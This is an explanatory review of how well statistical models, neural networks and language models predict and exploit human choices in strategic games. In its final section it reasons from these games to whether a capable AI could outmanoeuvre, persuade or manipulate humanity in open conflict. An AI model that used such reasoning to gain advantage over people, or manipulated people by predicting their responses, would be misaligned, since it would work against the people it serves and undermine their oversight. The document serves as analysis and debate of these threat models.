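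Evidence is divided on whether a crowd's mix of levels carries over to a new game. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) found that the cognitive hierarchy model fitted many games only slightly worse when they assumed the same average level in all of them. In Georganas and colleagues' experiment, the mix was stable across the four undercutting games, but the share of students at level 0 ranged from 1% to 43% across the six guessing games.

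Successful predictions about individuals come from watching the person play the same game or a very similar one. The programs that beat people at rock-paper-scissors learned each person's habits over hundreds of rounds, and Rampal's experienced players had just seen their opponent win or lose a nearly identical game. Neither the programs nor the players needed to assume that the person had a fixed level of reasoning.

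## Forecasting human choices with statistical and language models

A player who has never seen an opponent can still use a general model of how people choose. Economists have fitted such models to many laboratory games and estimated how much a player would earn by relying on them. Neural networks trained on large collections of human choices predict more accurately than these models. General-purpose language models learn a good deal about people from text, and researchers have tested how well they play games in which it helps to understand the opponent.

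### The cognitive hierarchy model

Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced the cognitive hierarchy model in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004). In this model, a player who takes k steps of reasoning knows the relative frequencies of people who take 0 to k − 1 steps, and is mistaken only in believing that nobody else takes k or more.

A Poisson distribution gives the share of people who take k steps:

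f(k) = τᵏ · e^(−τ) / k!

The single parameter, τ, is the average number of steps. Each share is τ/k times the one before it, so deep reasoners are rare, which Camerer and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory. With τ at 1.5, the model makes these predictions for a two-thirds beauty contest:

| Steps | Share of people | Average they expect | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | – | 50 on average |
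| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | About 34 | About 22.7 |

The whole crowd would average 33.5, and the target would be 22.3. In the Danish newspaper contest, the actual figures were 32.4 and 21.6.

The value of τ varies between groups of players. Camerer and colleagues estimated it for 24 sets of beauty-contest results and found a median of 1.3. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers, 3.0 for entrants in the three 1997 newspaper contests and 3.7 for game theorists. In a version of the game with an equilibrium of 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 a round roughly doubled τ.

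Camerer and colleagues suggest assuming a τ of 1.5 for a new game. A reader who did this in the 1997 newspaper contests would have guessed about 22, but the winning numbers were between 13 and 17.

### What a forecast is worth

Camerer and colleagues also calculated the "economic value" of a forecast. Using the recorded choices from an experiment, they worked out what a player would have earned by best-responding to the forecast, then subtracted what the real players earned on average. A perfect forecast, based on the choices people made, gives the highest possible value.

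One of their examples is a two-player zero-sum game from an experiment by Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001). The first player chooses top, middle or bottom, and the second chooses left, centre or right. In the experiment, second players chose left 13% of the time, centre 4% and right 83%. The table gives the first player's winnings.

| First player's move | Against left | Against centre | Against right | Average against the recorded choices |
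|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.57 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.17 |

At equilibrium, the first player chooses bottom in two-thirds of rounds, splits the rest between top and middle, and averages −0.33, which is the value of the game. The people in this role chose the three moves about equally often and averaged about −0.5. Always choosing bottom would have earned −0.17, so modelling added about 0.16 a round over equilibrium play.

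The cognitive hierarchy model predicted that 84% of second players would choose right, because right is the best reply to an opponent who plays at random. A first player who trusted this forecast would have chosen bottom every time and captured all of the added gain. An equilibrium forecast makes all three moves look equally good.

Camerer and colleagues repeated the calculation for five sets of experiments. Three consisted of simple games in which each player had two to four options. The fourth contained 22 games in which players have to randomise at equilibrium. In the fifth, 12 players decided whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. To forecast each set, the researchers estimated τ from the other four, so they used no data from the games they were predicting.

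| Experiments | Actual earnings | Extra from an equilibrium forecast | Extra from the cognitive hierarchy forecast | Extra from a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and Wilson | 195 | 5 | 13 | 48 |
| Cooper and Van Huyck | 586 | 30 | 55 | 78 |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | 264 | 15 | 22 | 42 |
| Games with randomised equilibria | 328 | −17 | 132 | 380 |
| Market entry | 118 | 2 | 10 | 58 |

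Best-responding to an equilibrium forecast is roughly the same as playing the equilibrium, so the added gain from modelling is roughly the last column minus the equilibrium column. The cognitive hierarchy forecast captured 52% of that gain in Cooper and Van Huyck's games, 38% in the games with randomised equilibria, and between 14% and 26% in the other three sets.

In four of the five sets of games, using the forecast would have raised a player's earnings by only 7% to 9%. In the fifth, the games with randomised equilibria, it would have raised earnings by 40%, and a perfect forecast would have more than doubled them. These figures assume that the other players would not have reacted, because the calculation uses choices they had already made.

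A forecast can also be right about the general pattern and still earn nothing. In a betting game that Sovik (2000) tested, one of four equally likely states, A to D, is true. The first player learns only whether the true state is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. The second player recognises A and D but cannot tell B from C. If both players agree to bet, the second player loses 32 to the first in state A, wins 28 in B, loses 20 in C and wins 16 in D.

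If both players reason far enough, they never bet against each other. The second player always refuses in state A, so a first player who knows only that the state is A or B can lose 28 but never win 32. That player should refuse too, and the same reasoning then rules out the other bets.

In the experiment, first players bet 77% of the time when they knew the state was A or B, and 53% of the time when they knew it was C or D. A second player who could not tell B from C would have won an average of (0.77 × 28 − 0.53 × 20)/2, or about 5.5, by betting. With τ at 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model correctly predicted that people would bet often, but it predicted rates of 46% and 89%. At those rates, the same bet would lose about 2.5 on average. A second player who trusted the model would have refused the bet and won nothing, as an equilibrium player would.

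### Models trained on human choices

A model with more parameters and more data can correct some of these errors. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games, with two options for each player. The 4,673 participants, all from the United States, each played 20 games online, facing a new opponent each time and seeing no results until the end. The researchers then trained a neural network to use a game's eight payoffs to predict what share of people would choose each option.

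The table compares its forecasts with others on games left out of training. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Typical error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 40 | 22% |
| Half the people choose each option | 30 | 0% |
| Level-2 theory with fixed settings | 13 | 79% |
| Level-k theory with settings adjusted to each game | 10 | 89% |
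| Neural network alone | 9 | 92% |

The equilibrium forecast has a larger error than assuming an even split, partly because it often predicts that everyone will make the same choice. The level-2 theory has a much smaller error. It assumes that people dislike risk and sometimes pick the worse option, especially when the two are close in value.

The neural network probably predicts these data almost as well as any model could. Only about 39 people played each game, so even a perfect forecast would typically be off by six or seven points by chance.

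Zhu and colleagues then used neural networks to adjust the theory's settings from game to game, which closed most of the gap. The biggest improvement came from letting people's own consistency vary. People chose less consistently when the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning to find, and more consistently when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff. An exploiter could use these patterns to judge where mistakes are likely.

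The forecasts were equally good for 500 new games played by 1,008 new people. The adjusted theory explained 91% of the variation and the fixed version 81%. But the same procedure generated both sets of games, and both groups of participants came from the same website, so this tested the forecasts on new examples of a familiar kind of game.

The model loses more accuracy when it is applied to a different kind of game. When Camerer and colleagues estimated τ from other sets of experiments instead of the set they were predicting, the model's average squared error rose by about a fifth in the games with randomised equilibria and more than doubled in two other sets. In the market-entry game it rose about ninefold, which left the model barely more accurate than equilibrium.

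Better predictions do not always earn a player more money. In a game with two options, a forecast helps only if it changes which option looks better. In many of Zhu and colleagues' games, one option pays more whatever the other player does, so a player does not need a forecast. Zhu and colleagues did not calculate how much their models' predictions would have earned.

Centaur is a language model designed to predict human choices in any psychology experiment that researchers can describe in words. Its developers further trained Llama 3.1 on data from 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in 2025, reports that Centaur predicts new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models do. It also predicts choices in familiar tasks with a new story or a changed structure, and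 in new types of task.

Critics have mostly objected to what Centaur's developers conclude from this accuracy. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that however well Centaur predicts behaviour, it cannot lead to a unified theory of cognition because it proposes no cognitive mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur performs remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns.

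An exploiter can use an accurate prediction without knowing why it is accurate, as odds-chess engines do when they train against imitations of human play. Knowing why becomes more useful when the exploiter's moves put people in situations missing from the data, as the adversaries in Dezfouli and colleagues' work could.

### Language models in beauty contests

Language models tend to guess lower than people in beauty contests. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that models in a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues guessed about 18, while people had averaged 37. The target for a crowd that averages 37 is 24.7, so a guess of 18 is nearly seven points too low. If every player were a model guessing 18, the target would be 12.

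Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) add in *Not Yet* that the models in that experiment failed to use the dominant strategy in a two-player game. Guessing 0 is best whatever the opponent guesses, so the models failed at reasoning rather than at predicting people. In larger groups, the models may instead have guessed low because they overestimated how far people reason, as many Spektrum readers did.

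Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5, a family of fairly small models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Up to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally guessed lower. The largest guessed 44.4 every time, which is the result of two rounds of elimination but far above any likely target.

Technical settings could affect a model's guesses more than reasoning did. The 3-billion-parameter model's guess was about 0.9 when Teo stored its parameters with four bits each and about 44.5 with eight bits each. Each model's guesses also clustered around one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses are spread over several levels of reasoning. Adding randomness to a model's answers widened its cluster but did not produce the other clusters found in human guesses.

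Teo also tested whether the models would change their play over ten rounds of a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared fund, which pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Each player earns most by contributing nothing, although all four do better if everyone contributes. People's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly at every model size.

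The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but it did not cut its contribution in a known final round. Teo concludes that these models recall a level of reasoning associated with a type of game rather than working out what to do as the game develops. Larger models can behave differently. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models by Affonso in which models stopped cooperating in the final round.

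People's guesses also change when they know they are playing against language models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) in which the same people played beauty contests against other people and against a language model. They chose significantly lower numbers against the model, much as Agranov and colleagues' students did against economics graduates. If models guess about 18, people are right to adjust downwards. But a forecast of their guesses against models will be too high if it is based on how people play each other.

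### Colonel Blotto

In the beauty contest, deeper reasoning always leads to a lower number. In Colonel Blotto, a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't shift choices in one consistent direction. Each side divides a fixed budget among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it.

Dagaev and colleagues ran a version with nine states and a budget of 100 campaign trips. The player who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the player with more states wins the match. A tie in a state or in the match counts as half a win for each side.

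An opponent who knows a player's allocation can always beat it by giving up the state where that player makes the most trips and using the trips saved to win every other state by one. At equilibrium, players therefore have to choose their allocations at random.

Dagaev and colleagues measure depth of reasoning by how many states a player gives up. Level 0 spreads the trips evenly, with 11 or 12 in each state. Level 1 gives up one state and makes 12 or 13 trips to each of the other eight, which beats level 0 in nearly all of those eight. Each higher level gives up one more state so it can make more trips than the level below to the states that remain.

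A level-4 player contests five states, the smallest number that guarantees a majority, and makes about 20 trips to each. A level-5 player contests only four, so the result depends on the states the player has supposedly given up.

In late 2025, more than 200 people entered three tournaments. Each person could submit one allocation per tournament, and each allocation played every other entry once. The first tournament had only human entries, and the second added one entry from each language model. The third had 207 human entries and 207 from 26 models.

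People took all top ten places in each of the three tournaments. Those who reasoned to level 4 scored significantly more points than level-0 players in every tournament, while those who reasoned to levels 1 to 3 had no significant advantage. Going beyond level 4 helped a little in the first tournament but not reliably in the others.

The best entries also sent a few trips to the states they had mostly given up. The first tournament's winner made 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states and took 81% of the available points. It contested five states but sent at least three trips to each of the others, enough to beat anyone who sent 0, 1 or 2 there. In two of the contested states it made 21 trips, enough to beat anyone who split their trips evenly across five states, with 20 in each.

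Many of the models did not reason this far. In the third tournament, 27% of the models' entries were at level 0, compared with 7% of human entries, and 19% were at level 4, compared with 48% of human entries. The models also relied heavily on a few numbers. Of all the numbers they submitted, 43% ended in 1, perhaps because 100 trips split evenly among nine states is about 11 each.

Models vary widely around the average. Each match shares out exactly one point, so the average for people in the third tournament can also be calculated from the models' scores.

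| Entrant | Average score out of 413 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 294 |
| Grok 4 | 290.5 |
| GPT-5 | 277 |
| o3 | 267.5 |
| Human entries | 238 |
| Qwen3-Max | 238 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 210 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 209 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 178 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 |

The other models, versions of Mistral, GLM, MiniMax, Kimi, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, all scored below the human average. The four strongest models scored well above it, but none of their entries reached the top ten. Each had only eight to ten entries, and all 26 models date from 2025 or earlier.

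People hardly changed their allocations when models joined the tournament, even though many of the models' entries were at level 0. This differs from the beauty contest, perhaps because a player who expects a more sophisticated opponent in that game knows to guess lower. In Blotto, expecting a different opponent does not by itself suggest a better allocation.

### Judging an opponent from past moves

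The weaker models in the Blotto tournaments reasoned too little. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) report that newer models make a different kind of mistake. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B on four games they had designed or adapted so that each level of reasoning up to at least the ninth leads to a different move.

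In one of the games, each player asks for between 50 and 70 points and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 24 if the request is exactly two below the opponent's. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers from the published version, so a model could not succeed by recalling the standard answer.

The models received either a description of how deeply the opponent reasoned or 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the lowest and highest rates at which the four models chose exactly the right move.

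| Game | With a description of the opponent | With 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 points | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| A five-player version of a similar game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| An auction in which every bidder pays | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

When given a description, the models nearly always worked out each best response. Their errors usually came from taking the wrong number of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest scores in this condition because it often stopped one step short, but it was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time in every game.

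When the models were given only the past moves, their accuracy fell sharply in two of the games, although the moves contained enough information to identify the opponent's level. Most answers in the auction were still within one level of the right one, but hardly any were in the game of dividing 20 points. The models also sometimes reasoned too far. Against a level-0 opponent, they often identified the opponent correctly but then went several steps beyond the best response.

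The models did better when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent might expect them to do. When given past moves, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote such reasoning in only 6% of cases, and its accuracy was 40% in those cases and 19% in the rest. The models may have reasoned this way more often in easier cases, so the difference does not prove that the reasoning improved accuracy.

The opponents in this study were simulated. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, an earlier study of GPT-4 and other models, did include tests with people, but only in two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Dagaev and colleagues summarise the earlier study as finding that, overall, the models played well in games of self-interest and poorly in games that require coordination.

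Language models do better at judging opponents who repeat simple patterns. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared models with 411 people who had played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 programs. Some programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would beat the opponent's last one. Others used patterns in the opponent's earlier moves to predict the next move and try to beat it.

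Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the programs with fixed patterns. These models found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates against the simpler programs. The models also exploited two of the more complex programs, against which people did little better than chance. The smaller gpt-oss-120b did worse as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use such a long record.

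To find out how the players differed, Wang and colleagues looked for short computer programs that predicted each player's moves. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs. The program that best described people tracked only how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 was even more detailed. These programs are only hypotheses about how the players chose, but they predicted human moves about as well as a neural network did.

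Both people and language models generally did worse against the programs that adapted to them. The fitted programs suggest a reason, since they all predict the opponent's next move but none accounts for an opponent who is doing the same.

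## Arguments from these games to AI advantage over people

People who disagree about how easily a very capable AI could outmanoeuvre humanity often cite the same games, especially chess. They differ over how much of what happens in a game would also happen outside it.

### Limits on prediction

Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why an AI might have little room to improve on people. Some tasks, like tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that extra intelligence barely helps. They put many predictions about chaotic systems in the second group, because small errors in these systems grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only ten days. Weather forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than a guess based on the local climate.

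Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole does, but Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, it would be harder for an AI to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

Programs have exploited people in games with much less than precise control. The rock-paper-scissors program at Zhejiang University gained 0.12 a round over equilibrium play. If about a third of the rounds were ties, it predicted only about two moves in five correctly. This kind of exploitation requires knowing how often people do something, and Heninger and Johnson accept that such statistics are often predictable in simple chaotic systems. In more complicated ones, the statistics change unpredictably. People's guesses in beauty contests also change, but the guesses move towards the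 equilibrium when the same group keeps playing and sees the results.

A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay objects that acting well often requires little prediction. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, without working out its whole path. Near-equilibrium poker programs similarly have a reply ready for each action, without forecasting which one a particular opponent will choose. Limits on predicting people therefore restrict how much more a program can win by modelling its opponents, but don't reduce what it wins from their mistakes through equilibrium play.

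Another commenter suggests that people could protect themselves by basing decisions on high-quality randomness. This works in matching pennies, where a person who tosses a coin breaks even on average against any program, but it works badly in chess, where most random moves are blunders.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His evidence includes the Good Judgement Project, in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The project scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The last column of the table below shows the probability a forecaster would have to give the correct answer every time to get each score.

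| Forecasters | Score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

The project's best participants, called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

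These results show that it is possible to forecast much better than the typical forecaster, but they are weaker evidence that it is possible to do much better than the best ones. The questions also covered fairly short periods. Sotala cites earlier research by Philip Tetlock in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Unlike poker players, the forecasters had no opponent who could learn their predictions and act to prove them wrong.

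AI forecasters can now produce similar estimates cheaply. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares two of them on a question that will not be settled until 2040. One gave 7%, in five minutes and for $8, and the other gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one reads the question. Their agreement does not show which forecaster is most accurate, or whether any of them is near the limit of what anyone could predict.

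### Foreseeing a loss without foreseeing the moves

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a chess player who could predict a stronger opponent's every move could play those moves and would be at least as strong as the opponent. A weaker player therefore can't predict every move, but can still predict that they will lose.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, illustrates the point with an imaginary chess machine. For any position, he would estimate how likely the former world champion Garry Kasparov is to make each move, and the machine would pick a move at random with those probabilities. On every turn, Yudkowsky would make the same forecast against the machine as against Kasparov. Yet he would lose badly to Kasparov and easily beat the machine, which would often play his bad guesses.

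A companion essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, explains that the result is predictable because Kasparov's goal is known and he is good at reaching it. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them through an unfamiliar city can expect to reach the airport without knowing which turns the friend will take. One commenter finds nothing mysterious in this, since a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable even though nobody can say when the heating will come on.

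Yudkowsky's argument does not require the stronger side to predict anyone. He notes that predicting a player's exact moves, including mistakes, would be a problem of psychology rather than chess. The argument fits the poker matches well because Libratus and Pluribus won without models of the professionals they faced.

Predicting the winner requires knowing which side is stronger in that particular contest, and general reasoning ability is an unreliable guide to that. A player who reasons all the way to 0 in a beauty contest usually loses to people who reason less deeply. A stronger player can also lose by starting too far behind. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates their own chance of beating the engine Stockfish from a level start at 1 in 1.3 million, and asks how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up to make the game fair. Giving up a rook makes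 long games roughly fair between the engine Leela and a player rated 2,400.

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story about a small-town chess club, argues that people underestimate how much skill lies above their own. Its main character, Mr. Humman, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master rated at least 2,400. That would require a rating of about 2,330, and his is far lower. He believes that top players have different strengths, so none is simply better than another. Another character replies that ratings predict results because if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third.

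That pattern is common, but Go has an exception. KataGo beats amateurs, an adversary program trained against KataGo beats it, and amateurs beat the adversary. A rating earned against ordinary opponents does not show how well a program will do against an opponent that has found its flaw.

But a flaw matters only if an opponent can reach a position that exposes it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish evaluates as winning but that are drawn. Stockfish still beats every human player, because people cannot steer ordinary games into such positions. The essay concludes that an AI would not have to be better than people at everything to defeat them.

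### People with AI tools

In the story, Mr. Humman offers to team up with the master, who politely declines because Humman has nothing to add. Barak and Edelman base much of their case on people being useful members of a team with AI. They expect people facing a dangerous AI to have powerful AI tools of their own, whereas a person playing a chess engine plays alone.

Barak and Edelman distinguish AI systems by the time span of their goals. A short-term system produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term system pursues a strategy over years, as the head of a company does. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, because better information processing helps less and less as plans grow longer and involve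 more people.

As evidence, they cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored 1.2 above. The executives earned about three times as much as the doctors, so companies evidently value something that the test does not measure. But the comparison covers only the human range, so it can't show how much an ability far outside that range would help someone run a company.

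Chess gives only temporary support to the idea that tools can protect people against AI. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would add nothing to the team. Tools protect people only while people can improve on what the tools would do alone, or while the tools are a match for the AI they face.

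Go supports them better. Kellin Pelrine beat a superhuman bot by himself, using a method that a much weaker program had discovered.

Barak and Edelman also explain why success in games may not carry over to long-term strategy. A program learning by trial and error learns nothing useful from an attempt that hits a dead end. If each step has a 5% chance of ending that way, about 8% of attempts get through 50 steps, but only 0.6% get through 100. This is less of a problem in games, which allow few legal moves and let a program return to an earlier position and try something else. Since the essay appeared, this kind of training has also worked well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and, unlike in running a company or a country, the program can start again.

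A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that gives it a large advantage, so showing that most would fail is not enough. This is a fair objection to the essay's confident title, but it weakens the argument about learning less, because the AI would still have to identify the one good strategy without testing the others.

### A proof from four assumptions

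Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, offers a formal argument that a person could prevent a machine from being superhuman in every game. He considers two-player games in which both sides see every move, and has the person and the machine play each seat equally often. One side outperforms the other if it has the higher expected payoff. He then makes four assumptions:

- **Superhuman AI:** a machine exists that outperforms the person in at least one game, is never outperformed in any game, and never plays worse than the average human.
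- **Access:** the person can read the machine's code at any time, and so knows its strategy.
- **Rationality:** the person plays the best response to that strategy.
- **Freedom of the mind:** the machine cannot copy the person's brain or predict their choices.

Ismail uses a long centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to stop or let a pot grow, to prove that these assumptions contradict one another. The equilibrium is to stop at once, but in experiments people overwhelmingly continue and earn more. A machine that followed the equilibrium would therefore do worse than the average human, so it would not count as superhuman.

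Suppose instead that the machine usually stops at once but sometimes continues. In a game with ten turns, stopping immediately earns it 2, and the most it could ever earn is 12. If it stops at once more than three-quarters of the time, its average is below

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.5

Ismail counts anything under 5 as below average here, so the machine has to continue more often than that. But the person has read its strategy and can choose the best point to stop. The machine cannot anticipate this choice, so the person earns more over the two seats. The person therefore outperforms the machine, which contradicts the definition of superhuman.

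A superhuman machine is possible if any one of the other three assumptions fails. Without access, the person may be wrong about the machine's strategy. Without rationality, the person may know the strategy and still reply badly. Without freedom of the mind, the machine may predict what the person will do and reply to it first. Ismail therefore recommends strict rules against digitally copying human brains and wide access to research on superhuman AI.

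Access is the weakest assumption. A person could have every line of a large neural network's code and still be unable to work out what it will do in each situation, let alone the best response. Even with a frozen copy of KataGo, the Go researchers needed a great deal of computing to find a winning reply. If the machine kept learning, such a copy would also go out of date. The assumption that people are unpredictable is also doubtful on its own, given how well programs predict people in simple games. It is more plausible if people have access to the machine, since someone who can read its prediction of their next move can do something else.

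The definition of superhuman also makes the result narrower than it sounds. A machine that finishes behind a person in a single game is not superhuman, even if it wins every other game. Finishing ahead of the other player is also a poor measure of success outside zero-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than generous programs did. Ismail himself says that "winning" is not well defined in such games, according to King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024).

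A machine can also gain influence without finishing ahead in this sense. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) tested three learning algorithms in games where the person's and the machine's interests were not directly opposed. The algorithms let the machine determine which of several equilibria the two reached.

### What open conflict lacks

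Games usually have fixed rules, known payoffs, many repetitions and minor consequences for failure. A conflict between people and an AI might lack some or all of these features, which would affect near-equilibrium and exploitative play differently.

Fixed rules let a program consider every kind of move in advance. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it won't knock over the board. Without fixed rules, either side may do something the other never considered, which hurts both near-equilibrium and exploitative play. Near-equilibrium play suffers more because it loses its guarantee. One poker program that Lisý and Bowling tested was hard to exploit when opponents used the bet sizes in its own strategy, but it lost heavily when they used other sizes. An exploiter's knowledge of an opponent's habits may still be useful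 after the rules change.

Unknown payoffs mainly hurt equilibrium play. A program needs both sides' payoffs to compute an equilibrium, whereas an exploiter needs only its own payoffs and a prediction of how the opponent will act, which it can base on observation. But an exploiter that predicts people's behaviour from their assumed interests can also go wrong, as the extortionate programs did when students resisted unfair deals.

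The lack of repetition is a bigger problem for exploitative play than for equilibrium play. Li and Huang's poker program often ran out of hands before it could detect an opponent's biases. An equilibrium program can practise entirely against itself if it has an accurate simulation of the contest. An exploiter can partly make up for a short contest by studying other people beforehand, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did. Both kinds of player would also be more exposed to luck in a short contest. If a third of rounds are ties, an average gain of 0.12 a round in rock-paper-scissors means winning 39% of rounds and losing 27%, so even a good predictor would often fail to win a one-round contest.

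Severe failures also hurt exploitative play more than near-equilibrium play, because acting on a wrong model of an opponent can lose far more than acting on a correct one would have gained. Testing the opponent's reactions becomes dangerous too. A near-equilibrium player can account for how bad a disaster would be, but only if it started with the right rules and payoffs. If it has to learn these by trial and error in the real world, it has the same problem as an exploitative player.

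Sotala cites a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe both war and poker as uncertain but regular enough that the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. But a person also needs long practice with rapid, clear feedback to develop good intuitions. Poker players get this from thousands of hands, while generals fight few wars and may never learn which of their decisions made the difference.

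### Persuasion and prediction

An AI can get more practice at persuasion than at most kinds of conflict, because a chatbot can talk to thousands of people and loses little when it fails to convince one of them. Still, Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI would be especially good at social manipulation. They compare it to getting a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy, where being much cleverer helps surprisingly little.

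A different commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay thinks people are easy to manipulate, since many people already manipulate others well without being superintelligent. Another replies that the influence might not last, and that if an AI had to keep intervening to hold someone to a course, a nature retreat would be enough to clear that person's mind.

Neither position is based on measurements. Dogs and small children cannot follow a clever argument, so they are a poor guide to how adults would respond to one. But the success of human manipulators does not show how much more a cleverer manipulator could achieve.

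An AI could be very persuasive without being good at predicting people. An exploiter takes an opponent's strategy as given and looks for the best reply, whereas a persuader tries to change what the other person thinks or does. A strong argument can move many people in the same direction without the speaker knowing how any one of them will respond. A program could also predict someone's vote perfectly and be unable to change it.

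The two skills can work together, as they did in Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. Comparing it with an adversary trained without human data gave an estimate of how much the model of people helped. A similar test of persuasion would compare a chatbot that has an accurate model of each listener with one that makes the same case to everyone. The difference in how far they moved opinion would measure how much predicting listeners' responses helped.
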